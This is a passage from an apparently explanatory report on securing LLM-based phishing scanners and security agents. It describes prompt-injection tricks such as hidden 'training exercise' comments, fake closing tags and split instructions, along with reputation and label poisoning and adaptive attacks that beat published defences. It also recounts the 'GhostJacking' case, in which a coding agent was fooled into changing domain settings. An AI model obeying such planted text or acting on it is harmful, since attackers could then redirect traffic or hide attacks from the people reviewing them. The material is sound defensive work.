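Once a scanner has the real page, it may search the web or a database to find out whether the site is trustworthy. Cao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PhishAgent*, describe a detector that does both. It identifies the brand on the page, then collects a set B of known brands and a set D of known domains from its searches. It flags the page as phishing if:

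brand ∈ B and domain ∉ D

An attacker can therefore get a page through by adding its domain to D, and PhishAgent fills D from three places.

| Lookup | How an attacker could influence it |
|---|---|
| Web search for the page's own domain | Use a hacked site, an old domain or a shared host that search engines already list |
| Web search for the brand's name | Promote a site until it appears in the results |
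| Stored list of about 20,000 brands, built on Wikidata | Add a domain to a brand's public entry before the list's next update |

The first lookup is the weakest because it does not require the domain to belong to the brand on the page. Cao and colleagues included it because most phishing sites disappear before search engines list them. But if an attacker breaks into a bakery's website and adds a fake PayPal login, a search for the bakery's domain still finds the bakery, so the domain is in D and the page passes. Pages on Google Forms and other trusted services could pass for the same reason, and Zhang and colleagues report that large phishing campaigns increasingly use such services.

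Cao and colleagues measured what each lookup contributes by removing it and testing PhishAgent on 2,000 phishing and 2,000 harmless pages. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

| Version of PhishAgent | Phishing caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1,941 | 97 |
| Without the search for the domain | 1,997 | 612 |
| Without the search for the brand | 1,645 | 69 |
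| Without the stored list | 1,942 | 149 |

PhishAgent caught 56 more phishing pages without the domain search, so the search was probably already letting some through even though nobody was trying to manipulate it. But the search also prevented more than 500 false alarms, so a vendor can't simply remove it. Removing the stored list would rule out attacks through Wikidata and add only about 50 false alarms.

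In the paper's robustness tests, the researchers planted text in the HTML and screenshots of 500 phishing pages, and detection fell by at most about four percentage points. None of the tests targeted the three lookups. The researchers did not alter search results or brand entries, so the experiment does not measure how often planted reputation succeeds.

Other tools depend even more on outside information. *ScamFerret* (2025) describes a language-model agent that gathers its own evidence about a website and explains its verdict, for example by noting that the company behind the site does not exist. A scammer can get past that check by copying the name and address of a real company.

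In *ScamWorld*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam sites and gave AI agents ordinary tasks on them, such as buying a product. In a subset of the tests, they removed fake trust signals (invented reviews, trust seals and staff pages). The agents then detected the scams five percentage points less often, a difference too small to be conclusive. If anything, the fake signals had helped the agents detect the scams. However, these signals were on the scam sites themselves, and reviews on an apparently unrelated site might be more convincing.

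The same study documents a shop that posed as the supermarket chain ALDI and bought an advertisement to reach the top of a Google results page. Google's AI summary on that page stated that ALDI did not sell the television on offer. But contradictory evidence is useful only if the tool retrieves it. When Wu and colleagues told two models that they could consult other websites, neither did so in 100 attempts. Vendors should build such lookups into the program rather than leave them to the model.

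### Checking against independent records

Planted reputation is most effective when a tool counts repeated claims as separate evidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a good review is twice as likely for an honest shop as for a fraudulent one. Ten independent good reviews would multiply the odds that the shop is honest by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. If one person wrote all ten, they should multiply the odds by no more than 2, and by less if scammers routinely buy reviews. A tool should therefore group sources that share an owner, text or publication date before it weighs them.

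Records that an attacker cannot easily edit are better evidence. These include company registers, domain registration data, brands' own lists of their domains, and maintained lists like the one in Koide and colleagues' InjectDefuser. But each establishes only a narrow fact. A company register can confirm that a firm exists, but the scanner still needs evidence that the firm owns the website, such as official filings that list the domain. An old registration date is weak evidence if the domain recently changed owners.

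PhishAgent should not clear a page that carries another company's brand just because the page's domain appears in search results. It could send such pages to a slower check unless an independent record links the domain to the brand. The bakery's fake PayPal page would then go to the slower check, but so would some honest pages, such as those of shops that display a payment company's logo. The 612 false alarms are a reason not to block all of these pages automatically.

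### Poisoned labels and feedback

An attacker who can influence the training data can cause lasting mistakes in a detector. False user reports label legitimate sites as phishing, and shared threat feeds can spread the error to several vendors. PhishTank relies on volunteers to try to catch such reports. Cloaking can corrupt the data without any tampering, because a scanner that receives the harmless page may record a phishing address as safe. If that record becomes a training label, the next model learns from a false example.

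*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) describes the best-known experiment, in which an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. The attacker sends spam filled with ordinary words. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and starts to block legitimate mail, until the user turns it off. SpamBayes was a simple statistical filter, so the 1% figure does not apply directly to current phishing models.

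A targeted attack may need a much smaller share. Suppose a set of 100,000 training pages contains a certain login phrase 20 times, always on phishing pages. If an attacker gets 60 more pages with the phrase into the set under the label "harmless", only 25% of the pages with the phrase are now labelled phishing. The attacker has added less than 0.1% to the data, and overall accuracy would hardly change. (These numbers are also invented.)

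Systems that learn from their own results need particular care. PhishParrot automatically stores a visit as a successful example if all three of its detectors flag the page under the chosen profile and none flags it under the two standard profiles. An attacker could set up decoy sites that resemble a planned campaign but show phishing content only to, say, mobile users in Brazil. The language model might then recommend that profile for the real campaign, which targets different users. The database started with 624 successful examples, but the model receives only five at a time, so five decoys could supply all five. However, PhishParrot favours varied examples, which would make near-identical decoys less effective. Nakano and colleagues did not test such an attack.

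Provenance checks make poisoning harder. A vendor can record who supplied each label, what the page looked like at the time, and which network and device the scanner used. It can then limit how many labels any one reporter or feed contributes, and remove all of a source's labels if that source turns out to be unreliable. Agreement between five antivirus engines is weaker evidence if several copied the same feed. For the same reason, a vendor should not use a model's own verdict as a training label without separate confirmation.

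Careful labelling is slow. Three security engineers had to agree on every label in PhishParrot's initial database, and only 1,847 of 33,432 visits became examples, though many of the others may have been neither phishing nor cloaked. A vendor that blocks sites within minutes cannot wait for such agreement, but it can block a site on provisional evidence and keep the label out of the training data until someone has confirmed it. Before releasing a retrained model, the vendor can also compare it with the old one on a fixed set of hand-checked pages and separate the results by brand, because an average over all pages would hide an attack on a single bank.

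## Building a scanner that expects hostile content

Developers can't stop attackers from writing text that a scanner's model will read, but they can design the scanner so that such text rarely determines the verdict by itself. The best-tested design for phishing pages is InjectDefuser, which Koide and colleagues developed alongside their prompt injection tests. It hardens the prompt, looks up the brand's real domains and validates the model's answer. A complete product also needs code that prepares the page for the model and then decides how much weight to give the model's answer.

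### Comparing visible text with extracted text

The scanner first loads the page in a full browser, using a network and device like those of the likely victims, and waits for the scripts to run. It then collects two versions of the text. The first contains everything in the HTML, including comments, metadata and hidden elements. The second contains only what a visitor can see, which the scanner can work out from each element's size, position and colour, and from OCR on a screenshot.

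On the fake PayPal page at payp0l.com, the visible text might be a greeting and two field labels, while an HTML comment claims that the page is a university's phishing exercise. The scanner should either label the comment as invisible to visitors before passing it to the model or send it to a separate check. Deleting the comment would discard evidence, since legitimate companies have little reason to hide such a claim.

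Hidden text is only a weak warning sign, because ordinary sites hide menus, pop-ups and labels for screen readers. It is more suspicious if it makes the page look safer, which a scanner can test by scoring the page with and without it. If the fake PayPal page scores 0.95 on its visible content and 0.30 with the comment added, the comment is making the page look safer, as an attacker would want. The test needs a second call to the model, so a vendor might run it only on pages that ask for credentials. InjectDefuser does not include such a test. A vendor would have to measure how often harmless pages show a similar drop.

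The scanner also has to undo disguises that work because language models read HTML more loosely than browsers do. Koide and colleagues describe fake closing tags with look-alike characters, which a browser treats as ordinary text but a model may take for the end of the page. Giving the model the text that the browser's parser extracts, instead of the raw source, reduces this danger.

Simple code can also convert look-alike letters, remove zero-width characters and decode Base64. Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues tested such a filter on 50 disguised attack prompts in security logs (*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, 2026). It caught all 50 and raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless log lines. The result is partly circular, because the team built the filter to undo the same four disguises they used in the test.

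The scanner must keep the original web address for later checks. If a phisher replaces a Latin letter in a brand's domain with a Cyrillic lookalike, converting it back to Latin would turn the fake domain into the real one.

Comparing the two versions exposes hidden pretexts and padding. It does not catch a small but readable footer line that makes the same false claim, or cloaking that gives the scanner a different page.

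### Preparing the address and the prompt

A phisher can put a familiar name at the start of a web address. In paypal.com.account.payp0l.com, the registered domain is payp0l.com, and its owner can choose everything to the left of it. Ordinary code can reliably extract the registered domain using a public list of endings such as .com and .co.uk. InjectDefuser gives the model the full address and a separate list of its parts, including the subdomain, registered domain and path.

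The full address still contains whatever the attacker wrote. In the test on 200 combinations of planted phrases and addresses, the attack success rate against InjectDefuser was 0% for GPT-5 and Gemma 3, 7% for Llama 4 Maverick and 8% for Grok 4 Fast, counting refusals and errors. Grok's rate was lower, at 2%, with the detailed prompt and no InjectDefuser. A scanner could show the model only the registered domain, but the model would then lose useful clues, such as a bank's name in the path. Parsing also does little against a phishing page on a hacked site or a trusted hosting service.

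Next, the scanner has to separate the page from the developer's instructions. InjectDefuser puts the HTML between markers that contain a long random identifier, so an attacker cannot write a matching end marker in advance. The prompt tells the model to treat everything between the markers as untrusted, ignore fake markers there, and keep its role and output format. Unlike PhishLLM's prompt, it also warns the model about claims that a page is for research, education or a demonstration.

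Pandey and Bhujang tested simpler markers on a model that classifies security logs. They put each field between tags and told GPT-4o mini that the contents were untrusted. Fake administrator notes then got 15% of malicious records labelled "benign", down from 68%. Text that imitated the end of the record and a final verdict worked 17% of the time with or without the tags. Refusals did not count as successful attacks. The tags never changed, so random ones might do better. Adding a filter for suspicious keywords did not improve either result.

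A second language model can inspect the content before the main one receives it. Koutidis and colleagues tested this with NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for such filters, on 200 attack prompts in log entries. It raised the share of attacks detected from 25% to 94.5%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless lines. But the prompts all came from public collections of harmful requests, some disguised. A filter that detects requests for something dangerous may still accept a plausible note about a phishing exercise. The median time per check also rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Using a small model to select entries for the full filter cut the median to 0.18 seconds, but the share of attacks detected fell to 58%.

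Attackers can also split a message into fragments that look harmless. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) spread instructions over several log entries to evade filters that check one entry at a time. The method worked 76.4% of the time. A web page has many places to put fragments, so a filter should check the combined text as well as each element.

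Even a model that never obeys the page can still believe a false statement on it, so the scanner also needs evidence from elsewhere.

### Checking the brand's domain

InjectDefuser guesses the brand from the page's title and selected metadata, looks up that brand's domains in a maintained list, and adds them to the prompt. For the fake PayPal page, the prompt would include PayPal's real domains, so the model could detect that payp0l.com is not among them.

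An attacker can interfere with this lookup by leaving the brand's name out of the title and metadata, which few victims would notice. The model also makes the final comparison, so planted text might still persuade it that a mismatch is innocent. A safer design takes the brand from the logo and visible text, then applies a fixed rule in code. The rule flags a page if:

page asks for credentials, brand ∈ list, and registered domain ∉ domains(brand)

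This rule flags payp0l.com regardless of what the hidden comment contains. It also flags the fake PayPal login on the hacked bakery site. To evade the rule, the attacker has to make the scanner miss the brand or the request for credentials, for example by altering the logo.

The rule misses brands that are not on the list. It can also flag harmless shops that let customers log in with Google or pay through PayPal, so a mismatch should usually lead to a closer check instead of an automatic block. Maintaining the list takes so much work that Koide and colleagues made the lookup optional.

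### Restricting the answer

InjectDefuser asks the model for a true-or-false verdict, a risk score from 0 to 10, the brand and an explanation. A program then checks that all four fields are present, that each has an allowed value, and that the model has added no others. It can repair small formatting errors, but it treats serious ones as possible signs of manipulation. These checks protect later programs from answers in an unexpected language or verdicts other than true or false. A limit on the answer's length also reduces the resources that flooding can use up.

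A model restricted to a fixed output format can still give a wrong answer, and the restriction may make one more likely. When Pandey and Bhujang forced the model to choose from a few labels, fake administrator notes worked 33% of the time, compared with 15% with tags alone. They suggest that the restricted choice makes a model that partly believes the note more likely to answer "benign".

The schema should let the model express uncertainty. InjectDefuser's prompt tells the model to answer "unknown" if it lacks evidence, but the verdict field accepts only true or false. The program should also check that the fields agree, because a verdict of "not phishing" with a risk score of 9 is unusable.

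Pandey and Bhujang recommend that the model cite the specific fields that support any "benign" verdict. In a website scanner, code could check where each cited item came from and reject a "benign" verdict supported only by the page's description of itself.

### How well InjectDefuser works

Koide and colleagues tested InjectDefuser on their 2,000 copied login pages, the 225 altered versions of real phishing pages, and 250 harmless websites. In each cell, the first figure is for the minimal prompt and the second is for InjectDefuser. The attack success rates count refusals and broken outputs as successful attacks.

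| Model | Attack success, copied pages | Attack success, real pages | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% → 0.3% | 52.0% → 8.9% | 1.6% → 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% → 26.1% | 70.2% → 25.8% | 5.2% → 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% → 61.7% | 77.8% → 48.0% | 2.0% → 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% → 36.7% | 67.1% → 20.4% | 6.5% → 25.2% |

InjectDefuser helped every model, but the results varied widely among them. With Llama 4, nearly half of the attacks on real pages still worked. Part of the gain came from better instructions, since the detailed prompt alone had reduced the attack success rate on real pages to 20.9% for GPT-5, 43.6% for Grok, 62.2% for Llama and 45.3% for Gemma.

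GPT-5 had the most impressive failure rate on the copied pages, 0.3% (five failures in 2,000), but on real pages it failed 20 times in 225. The different mix of messages cannot explain this gap, because even if all five failures on the copied pages had come from flooding requests, the failure rate for those requests would have been only about 2%. Real phishing pages may look more plausible than templates at random addresses, so results on real pages are a better guide for vendors.

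Gemma's improvement came with far more false alarms. With InjectDefuser, it flagged 63 of the 250 harmless sites, a rate that would produce about 250,000 false alarms per million harmless pages. A model that flags more pages of every kind will also miss fewer attacked pages, so some of the fall in Gemma's attack success rate may have little to do with resisting injection. GPT-5 flagged only three harmless sites, but even that rate would produce about 12,000 false alarms per million.

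With GPT-5, a check took an average of 14.65 seconds, including 3.08 seconds for InjectDefuser's own processing outside the model. A vendor checking a million pages a day at that speed would need to run about 170 checks at once. The longer prompt added at least 573 tokens per page, which cost about $0.00072, or roughly $720 per million pages. The brand lookup, when used, added several dozen more tokens. The delay is therefore likely to be a bigger obstacle than the extra tokens, and most products would have to reserve such checks for pages that a faster check flags as suspicious.

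Koide and colleagues did not test the three parts separately, so a vendor cannot tell from these results which part contributed most. The planted messages were also not written to defeat InjectDefuser, and an adaptive attack might succeed more often. Karanjai and colleagues similarly combined input filters, a hardened prompt and output checks for security logs. Their defences reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still worked.

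### Combining independent signals

Adding a second check helps most when it fails on different pages. Suppose a language model misses 10% of phishing pages, a domain check misses 20%, and the product acts if either one flags a page. The share that both miss is:

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(domain check misses | model misses)

If the misses are independent, the joint miss rate is 0.10 × 0.20, or 2%. But the same planted text could make the model accept a page as harmless and make the domain check look up the wrong brand. If this trick accounts for all of the model's misses, the domain check misses those pages too, and the joint miss rate is 10%, the same as for the model alone.

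Two language models that read the same HTML are likely to share many mistakes. A domain's registration date, a file's behaviour when it runs and the sender's history with the recipient come from different sources, so one planted sentence is less likely to affect them all. A monotonic classifier would also help, because adding harmless content cannot lower its maliciousness score. Developers need to measure how often the checks fail together on pages built to fool them, as ordinary phishing pages may not reveal these shared failures.

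Each extra check can add false alarms. If one check wrongly flags 1% of harmless pages and another flags 0.5%, a product that blocks any page that either check flags could block up to 15,000 of every million harmless pages. It could instead block only on strong evidence and send pages on which the checks disagree for closer review.

One way to limit the damage from planted reassurance is to let the language model raise a page's risk score but never lower it. An attacker who fools the model then removes only its contribution to the score, and warnings from the scanner's other checks remain. But the model can then no longer clear false alarms from those checks, and clearing them may be one of the main reasons a vendor added it. A compromise is to let it clear weak warnings, such as a new domain, but not a brand mismatch on a login page.

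### When the check does not finish

A scanner should report "no phishing found" only after it completes the check. It should record refusals, timeouts, truncation and malformed answers as separate outcomes and escalate them.

| What happened | What the product records | What it does next |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal or content-filter error | The safeguard involved and any partial answer | Tries another model, or repeats the check without the hidden text |
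| Timeout | The time spent and the steps completed | Holds the item and allows one longer attempt |
| Truncation | The item's full length and the length the model received | Checks the remaining parts or runs the file in isolation |
| Malformed or contradictory answer | The original answer | Repairs trivial errors and escalates the rest |

Truncation is the easiest of these to overlook, because the model can return a normal-looking verdict on the part it received. Truncation may be one reason the models in Cloudflare's test caught only 12–18% of the scripts over 3 MB. The program that prepares the input has to detect the cut, since the model may have no way to detect it.

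Repeating a failed check can also help the attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that a page makes the model refuse 80% of the time, return "phishing" 10% of the time and return "not phishing" 10% of the time. A product that retries until it gets a verdict will clear the page half the time, even though each attempt has only a 10% chance of clearing it. Repeated refusals should therefore make the product more cautious, and they should stay on record even if a later attempt returns "not phishing".

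### Attacks on the review queue

Holding every unfinished item protects against refusal attacks but lets an attacker overload the people who review them. Suppose an email gateway checks a million messages a day and fails to finish 0.1% of them. Reviewing the 1,000 held messages at three minutes each takes 50 hours. An attacker who sends 20,000 messages that trigger refusals adds 1,000 hours.

The backlog creates the kind of delay ESET warns about. It can also make the system fail open when it was supposed to fail closed, because staff may approve messages without reading them properly or the product may release them automatically after a time limit.

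A vendor can reduce the reviewers' load by running an automatic second check before a person sees the item. It can also group messages that share a template, link or hidden passage, so that reviewers make one decision for thousands of copies. Limits for each campaign and a separate queue for established correspondents keep a flood of messages from delaying all mail. If holding a message is impractical, the gateway could deliver its text without the links and attachments.

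Browsers have less time, because a visitor will not wait for a reviewer. A browser can show the page but interrupt the visitor who starts to type a password. This is less disruptive than blocking the page, but it does not protect people from a scam that asks them to call a phone number.

An attacker can also exploit scanner failures to harm somebody else. If a shop displays customer comments, a rival could post text that makes the scanner refuse to analyse the page. The product should describe such a page as unchecked and not add it to a phishing blocklist or the training data.

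### Security agents that can act

Some security teams use AI agents that can search logs, close alerts, change settings or run other programs. An attacker who fools such an agent may be able to cause damage directly.

At the DEF CON 34 security conference, the startup Tenet demonstrated an attack of this kind through firewall logs. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes how the attacker sends a website a request that its firewall blocks and records. The request contains text that looks like a finding from a security scanner. When someone asks an AI agent to review the event, the agent accepts the finding and changes the organisation's domain settings to fix the supposed problem. The new settings can send web and email traffic to the attacker.

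Tenet claims the attack worked nine times out of ten against the coding agent Claude Code, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*. SC Media identifies the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6. The result comes from Tenet's own demonstration, and the company sells protection against rogue agents.

The same model did much better in *LogJack*, a benchmark of attacks through cloud logs. It never ran a planted command word for word, whereas Llama 3.3 70B did so 86.2% of the time. The tests measured different actions, so the results do not contradict each other. But Tenet also reports that it had one AI agent refine an attack on another, using each refusal to guide the next wording. A good score against a fixed set of messages is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker who can keep trying.

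*LogJack* also tested telling the models not to carry out any fixes. This instruction stopped most of them from running the planted commands, but Llama still ran them 30% of the time. To be sure that an agent cannot change a setting, a developer has to remove its permission to do so.

This is the idea behind least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes a strict version for agents. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input should not be able to trigger a harmful action. A model that judges web pages can meet this standard fairly easily, because it needs no tools. It can return its answer to ordinary code, which decides whether to warn, hold or block.

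An agent that responds to attacks needs more freedom, but Koutidis and colleagues restrict theirs to six types of action, such as blocking an address, quarantining a file or disabling a user. The model chooses an action and supplies the details, but never writes the command. Other code checks that the action is on the list and that each detail has the right form, then builds the command from a template and checks the finished command.

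These checks stop an attacker from inserting a new command, but an allowed action can still have the wrong target. For example, the company's own mail server has a valid address, but blocking it would cut off the company's email. An organisation also needs a list of protected systems, limits on how many actions the agent can take, and a way to reverse them. Koutidis and colleagues include such limits, and they recommend human review or a delay before the system acts.

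*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It recommends that system designers or operators, never the agent, decide which actions require human approval. It also recommends that agents stop and escalate when they are uncertain, and that they have no write access to logs, so that they can't erase evidence of an attack.

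By this standard, an agent should not close security alerts without supervision. Closing an alert can stop anyone from investigating the attack, even though it changes nothing on the affected computer. The agent could still rank alerts, collect evidence and propose closing them. This saves less labour, which is a serious drawback for teams that receive more alerts than they can read. A team might let the agent close alerts when an independent rule confirms that they are harmless, provided the alerts can be reopened and people check a random sample.

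Human approval is much weaker if the reviewer sees only the agent's account of what happened. Pandey and Bhujang found that text imitating a final verdict corrupted 96% of GPT-4o mini's summaries of malicious log entries, and still corrupted 38% when they restricted the output. Most of the corrupted summaries left out the attack or made it seem less serious instead of calling the entry benign, so a reviewer could easily miss the corruption.

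An attacker's text can look more trustworthy after an agent has repeated it. In one of Tenet's demonstrations, an agent that analysed error reports presented the attacker's suggested fix as its own finding, and a coding agent then carried it out. The approval screen should therefore show the exact action, the original evidence and which parts of that evidence an outsider could have written. Approval should be required only when a mistake would have serious consequences, because people who approve hundreds of routine actions a day will soon stop reading them.

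## Testing before release and monitoring afterwards

Suppose a vendor has built a website checker much like the design in the previous section. A full browser loads the page, a language model judges the address, HTML and screenshot, and ordinary code compares the domain with the brand's real domains. The checker's accuracy on ordinary phishing pages is little guide to its accuracy on pages written to fool it, so the vendor has to try attacking it before release.

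### What the attacker controls

The test plan starts with everything an attacker can influence and the failure that matters most for each item.

| What the attacker controls | Example | Failure that matters |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | A familiar name to the left of the real domain | The checker compares the wrong domain |
| Comments, metadata and hidden elements | A claim that the page is a training exercise | A "not phishing" verdict |
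| Logo and layout | A redrawn logo | The checker finds no brand, so it never checks the domain |
| Length | Thousands of harmless lines | The checker clears a page after reading only part of it |
| Forbidden or awkward content | Text about weapons | The check ends without a verdict and the product fails open |
| The server's response | A harmless page for scanners | The checker records the address as safe |
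| Outside sources | A hacked site with a good reputation | The domain's reputation outweighs a brand mismatch |

A team can check its list for gaps against MITRE ATLAS, a knowledge base of tactics, techniques and case studies in attacks on machine learning. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency include it in the reading list of their *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in 2023 with agencies from 16 other countries.

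### Matched pairs of pages

For each manipulation, the team builds pairs of phishing pages that are identical except for the change. It checks both pages in a pair at about the same time, with the same browser and network, and repeats each check several times.

Comparing the checker's results on each page before and after alteration is more informative than comparing two totals. Suppose the checker misses 5 of 100 unaltered pages and 12 of the same pages after alteration. The manipulation may have hidden seven more pages, or it may have hidden ten and exposed three that the checker had missed before. In the second case, the team has ten failures to study, and the three exposed pages may show which warning sign the attacker added by accident.

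The altered page also has to work. A tester should enter an invented password and confirm that it reaches the test server. The pages should stay on a closed network so that no real visitor finds them.

The test set should also include harmless pages that resemble attacks, such as a university's real phishing exercise, a shop with a payment company's logo, a site with hidden labels for screen readers, and a news article that quotes a prompt injection. Without them, a checker that flagged every page with hidden text would score very well.

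The team should start from real phishing pages, not templates. Pages from the same phishing kit should all go into the same set, either the development set or the final test set. If the team splits them, the final test will contain near copies of pages the developers have already worked on.

### What one average hides

The next table gives invented results for such a test. A wrong verdict means a missed detection on a phishing page or a false alarm on a harmless one. The unaltered phishing pages are the original versions of the altered ones.

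| Test pages | Number | Wrong verdict | No verdict | 95% finish within | Cost per 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing, unaltered | 1,000 | 20 | 0 | 5 s | $3 |
| Phishing, hidden links added | 400 | 8 | 0 | 5 s | $3 |
| Phishing, logo redrawn | 300 | 12 | 0 | 5 s | $3 |
| Phishing, stock override command | 200 | 4 | 2 | 5 s | $3 |
| Phishing, forbidden text | 50 | 1 | 30 | 9 s | $6 |
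| Phishing, false training claim | 50 | 35 | 0 | 5 s | $3 |
| Harmless | 10,000 | 12 | 5 | 5 s | $3 |

The checker gave the right answer on 11,871 of 12,000 pages, or 98.9%. But a phisher who adds a false training claim gets past it 70% of the time, and every phisher could add one.

Even without the harmless pages, the average depends on how many pages of each kind the testers happened to build. The checker wrongly cleared 6% of all altered pages, but it would have wrongly cleared about 30% if the test had included 400 training claims and 50 pages with hidden links. The vendor should therefore look at the worst row first.

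The result for the forbidden text is harder to interpret because it depends on how the product handles pages without a verdict. The attack got 1 of 50 pages through if the product holds those pages, and 31 if it fails open. The team should record the model's answer and the product's final action separately, because a later change to the product could turn a harmless refusal into a missed detection.

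Results by brand can reveal further weaknesses, but small differences may be noise. Koide and colleagues tested ten brands and counted refusals and broken outputs as successful attacks. They found that the highest and lowest attack success rates among the brands typically differed by 11–17 percentage points. With 200 pages per brand, much of that difference could be due to chance.

### How many harmless pages to test

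A small test cannot support a claim of very few false alarms. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance that n harmless pages produce no false alarm is:

(1 − f)ⁿ

If a detector has a false-alarm rate of f, the chance that it raises no false alarms on n randomly chosen harmless pages is (1 − f)^n. This falls to 5% when n is about 3/f. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%, a vendor needs to test about 3,000 harmless pages without a false alarm. For 0.01%, it needs about 30,000.

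GPT-5 with InjectDefuser wrongly flagged three of Koide and colleagues' 250 harmless sites, so its true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25% to 3.5%. Even if it had flagged none, the true rate could still have been 1.2%.

The formula assumes that the test pages are a random sample of the pages the product will meet. Testers can reasonably aim for this with harmless pages, but the assumption fails for attacks because attackers choose whatever works. If an attacker has studied the defence, a thousand failed injections in testing are only weak evidence that the next one will fail.

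### Attacks that respond to the defence

Fixed test sets make a defence look stronger than it is, because developers can keep adjusting the defence until it passes. The messages in the set are also often old ones that worked on earlier models. An adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the defence, is a much harder test.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks on 12 published defences for language models. Some target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model break its own rules. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. In one type of attack, a program wrote candidate messages, scored the results, kept the best messages and had a language model vary them. Other attacks used reinforcement learning or gradients. More than 500 people also tried to break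 some of the defences by hand in an online competition.

Most of the 12 defences failed more than 90% of the time. The table gives results for some of the defences against prompt injection. In these tests, an attack succeeded only if it made the model do what the attacker wanted, so a refusal or a broken answer did not count.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
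| Spotlighting | Marks off part of the prompt with special delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Flag injections with a separate detector | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Flags injections with a separate detector | 71% |
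| MELON | Runs the model a second time with a different request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

Fixed attacks from a standard benchmark had succeeded at rates as low as 1% against the first two defences and 2% against MetaSecAlign. Many of the messages that got past the detectors looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector could not have caught them without also flagging many harmless notes. Detectors face the same problem with pretexts on phishing pages.

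These results are a reason to distrust InjectDefuser's low attack success rates. Its markers and warnings work much like Spotlighting, and Koide and colleagues did not test it against adaptive attacks. The rates they measured are therefore better read as a lower bound on how often a determined phisher would succeed.

It is unknown how much better the phisher would do. Nasr and colleagues tested chatbots and agents, gave their programs a lot of computing power and often let them use detailed scores. A phisher usually gets less feedback from a live product, and would still have to get past the domain check and fool a person with the altered page.

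But the phisher can test attacks in advance, because InjectDefuser's code and prompt are public and anyone can pay to use the same commercial models. Limiting the feedback attackers receive is also weak protection. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, the participants succeeded in every scenario even with little information about the system. In a subset that allowed a comparison, the search program succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants together succeeded in all of them.

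A vendor should therefore test with both automated programs and people, and give them the model, the prompt and the details of every defence. It should also record how much effort the first reliable evasion took. A result such as "two testers found a message that worked on most pages after six hours" is more useful than a success rate because it gives some idea of which attackers could do the same. When the team blocks an evasion, it should add the message to the fixed set of tests, and the testers should start again.

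### Conditions for release

The vendor should agree the thresholds before anyone sees the results, because a team with a launch date will find reasons to excuse a bad number. For the imaginary checker, the conditions might be:

- no manipulation in the fixed tests gets more than 5% of phishing pages through
- the false positive rate is below 0.05% on at least 20,000 harmless pages
- every refusal, timeout and partial read leads to a hold or another check
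- 95% of checks finish within five seconds, and no page can cost more than ten times the usual amount
- testers with full access find no single message that gets most phishing pages through the whole product in two weeks

The checker in the table would fail the first and second conditions. The last condition applies to the whole product because testers will probably find a message that fools the model alone. If the domain check still catches most of those pages, the vendor can reasonably release the product while working on the model.

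Conditions can also conflict, as when a change reduces missed attacks but adds false alarms. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, recommend measuring such properties together and plotting versions against each other. A version is clearly better only if it improves on one measure without getting worse on any other. InjectDefuser was not a clear improvement for Gemma 3 by that standard, because it also added false alarms. In such cases, the vendor has to decide whether missed attacks or false alarms do its customers more harm.

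A staged rollout limits the damage from anything the tests missed. The new version first classifies live pages without affecting anyone, which exposes false alarms and delays. It then protects a small share of customers, and later all of them. The first stage is a poor test of security because attackers have no reason to adapt to results that have no effect.

Each stage needs a limit at which the vendor returns to the old version. The vendor can do this only if it has saved the old model, prompt, parser and thresholds together. If another company hosts the model, that company may withdraw the old version, so the vendor also needs a fallback, such as a feature classifier combined with the domain check.

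Any change to the model or prompt should trigger new tests, since even a more detailed prompt can make a model more vulnerable, as it did with Grok 4 Fast. The full test programme may take days, which is too slow when a vendor needs to stop an attack already under way. The vendor can instead run a short set of known evasions within minutes before releasing an urgent fix, and run the full programme afterwards. Running the short set every night would also help detect changes that a model provider has not announced.

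### Watching the product in use

Once the checker is live, refusals are one of the easiest warning signs to count. If it normally refuses 0.1% of 10,000 checks an hour, the vendor should expect about ten refusals, give or take six, and forty would justify an alert. An attack on one company might add only two or three, so the vendor should also count refusals by customer and by campaign.

Hidden text is too common to justify an alert on every page that contains it. Better triggers are hidden text that makes a page look safer, or the same hidden passage on many new domains. A series of almost identical pages with slightly different hidden text may mean an attacker is practising. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the NCSC, David C similarly says that attackers usually need several attempts against AI systems that use tools, so failed tool calls can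 give an early warning.

He recommends logging enough to investigate, possibly including everything the model receives and returns. For an email scanner, that could mean storing private messages. The vendor has to limit who can read the logs and how long it keeps them, but deleting them sooner makes later investigations harder.

Alerts will miss some attacks, so people need to review some of the pages that the product allowed. Vassilev and colleagues cite a result that detecting adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model err, is equivalent to classifying them correctly. Adding alerts is therefore not an easy substitute for improving the model.

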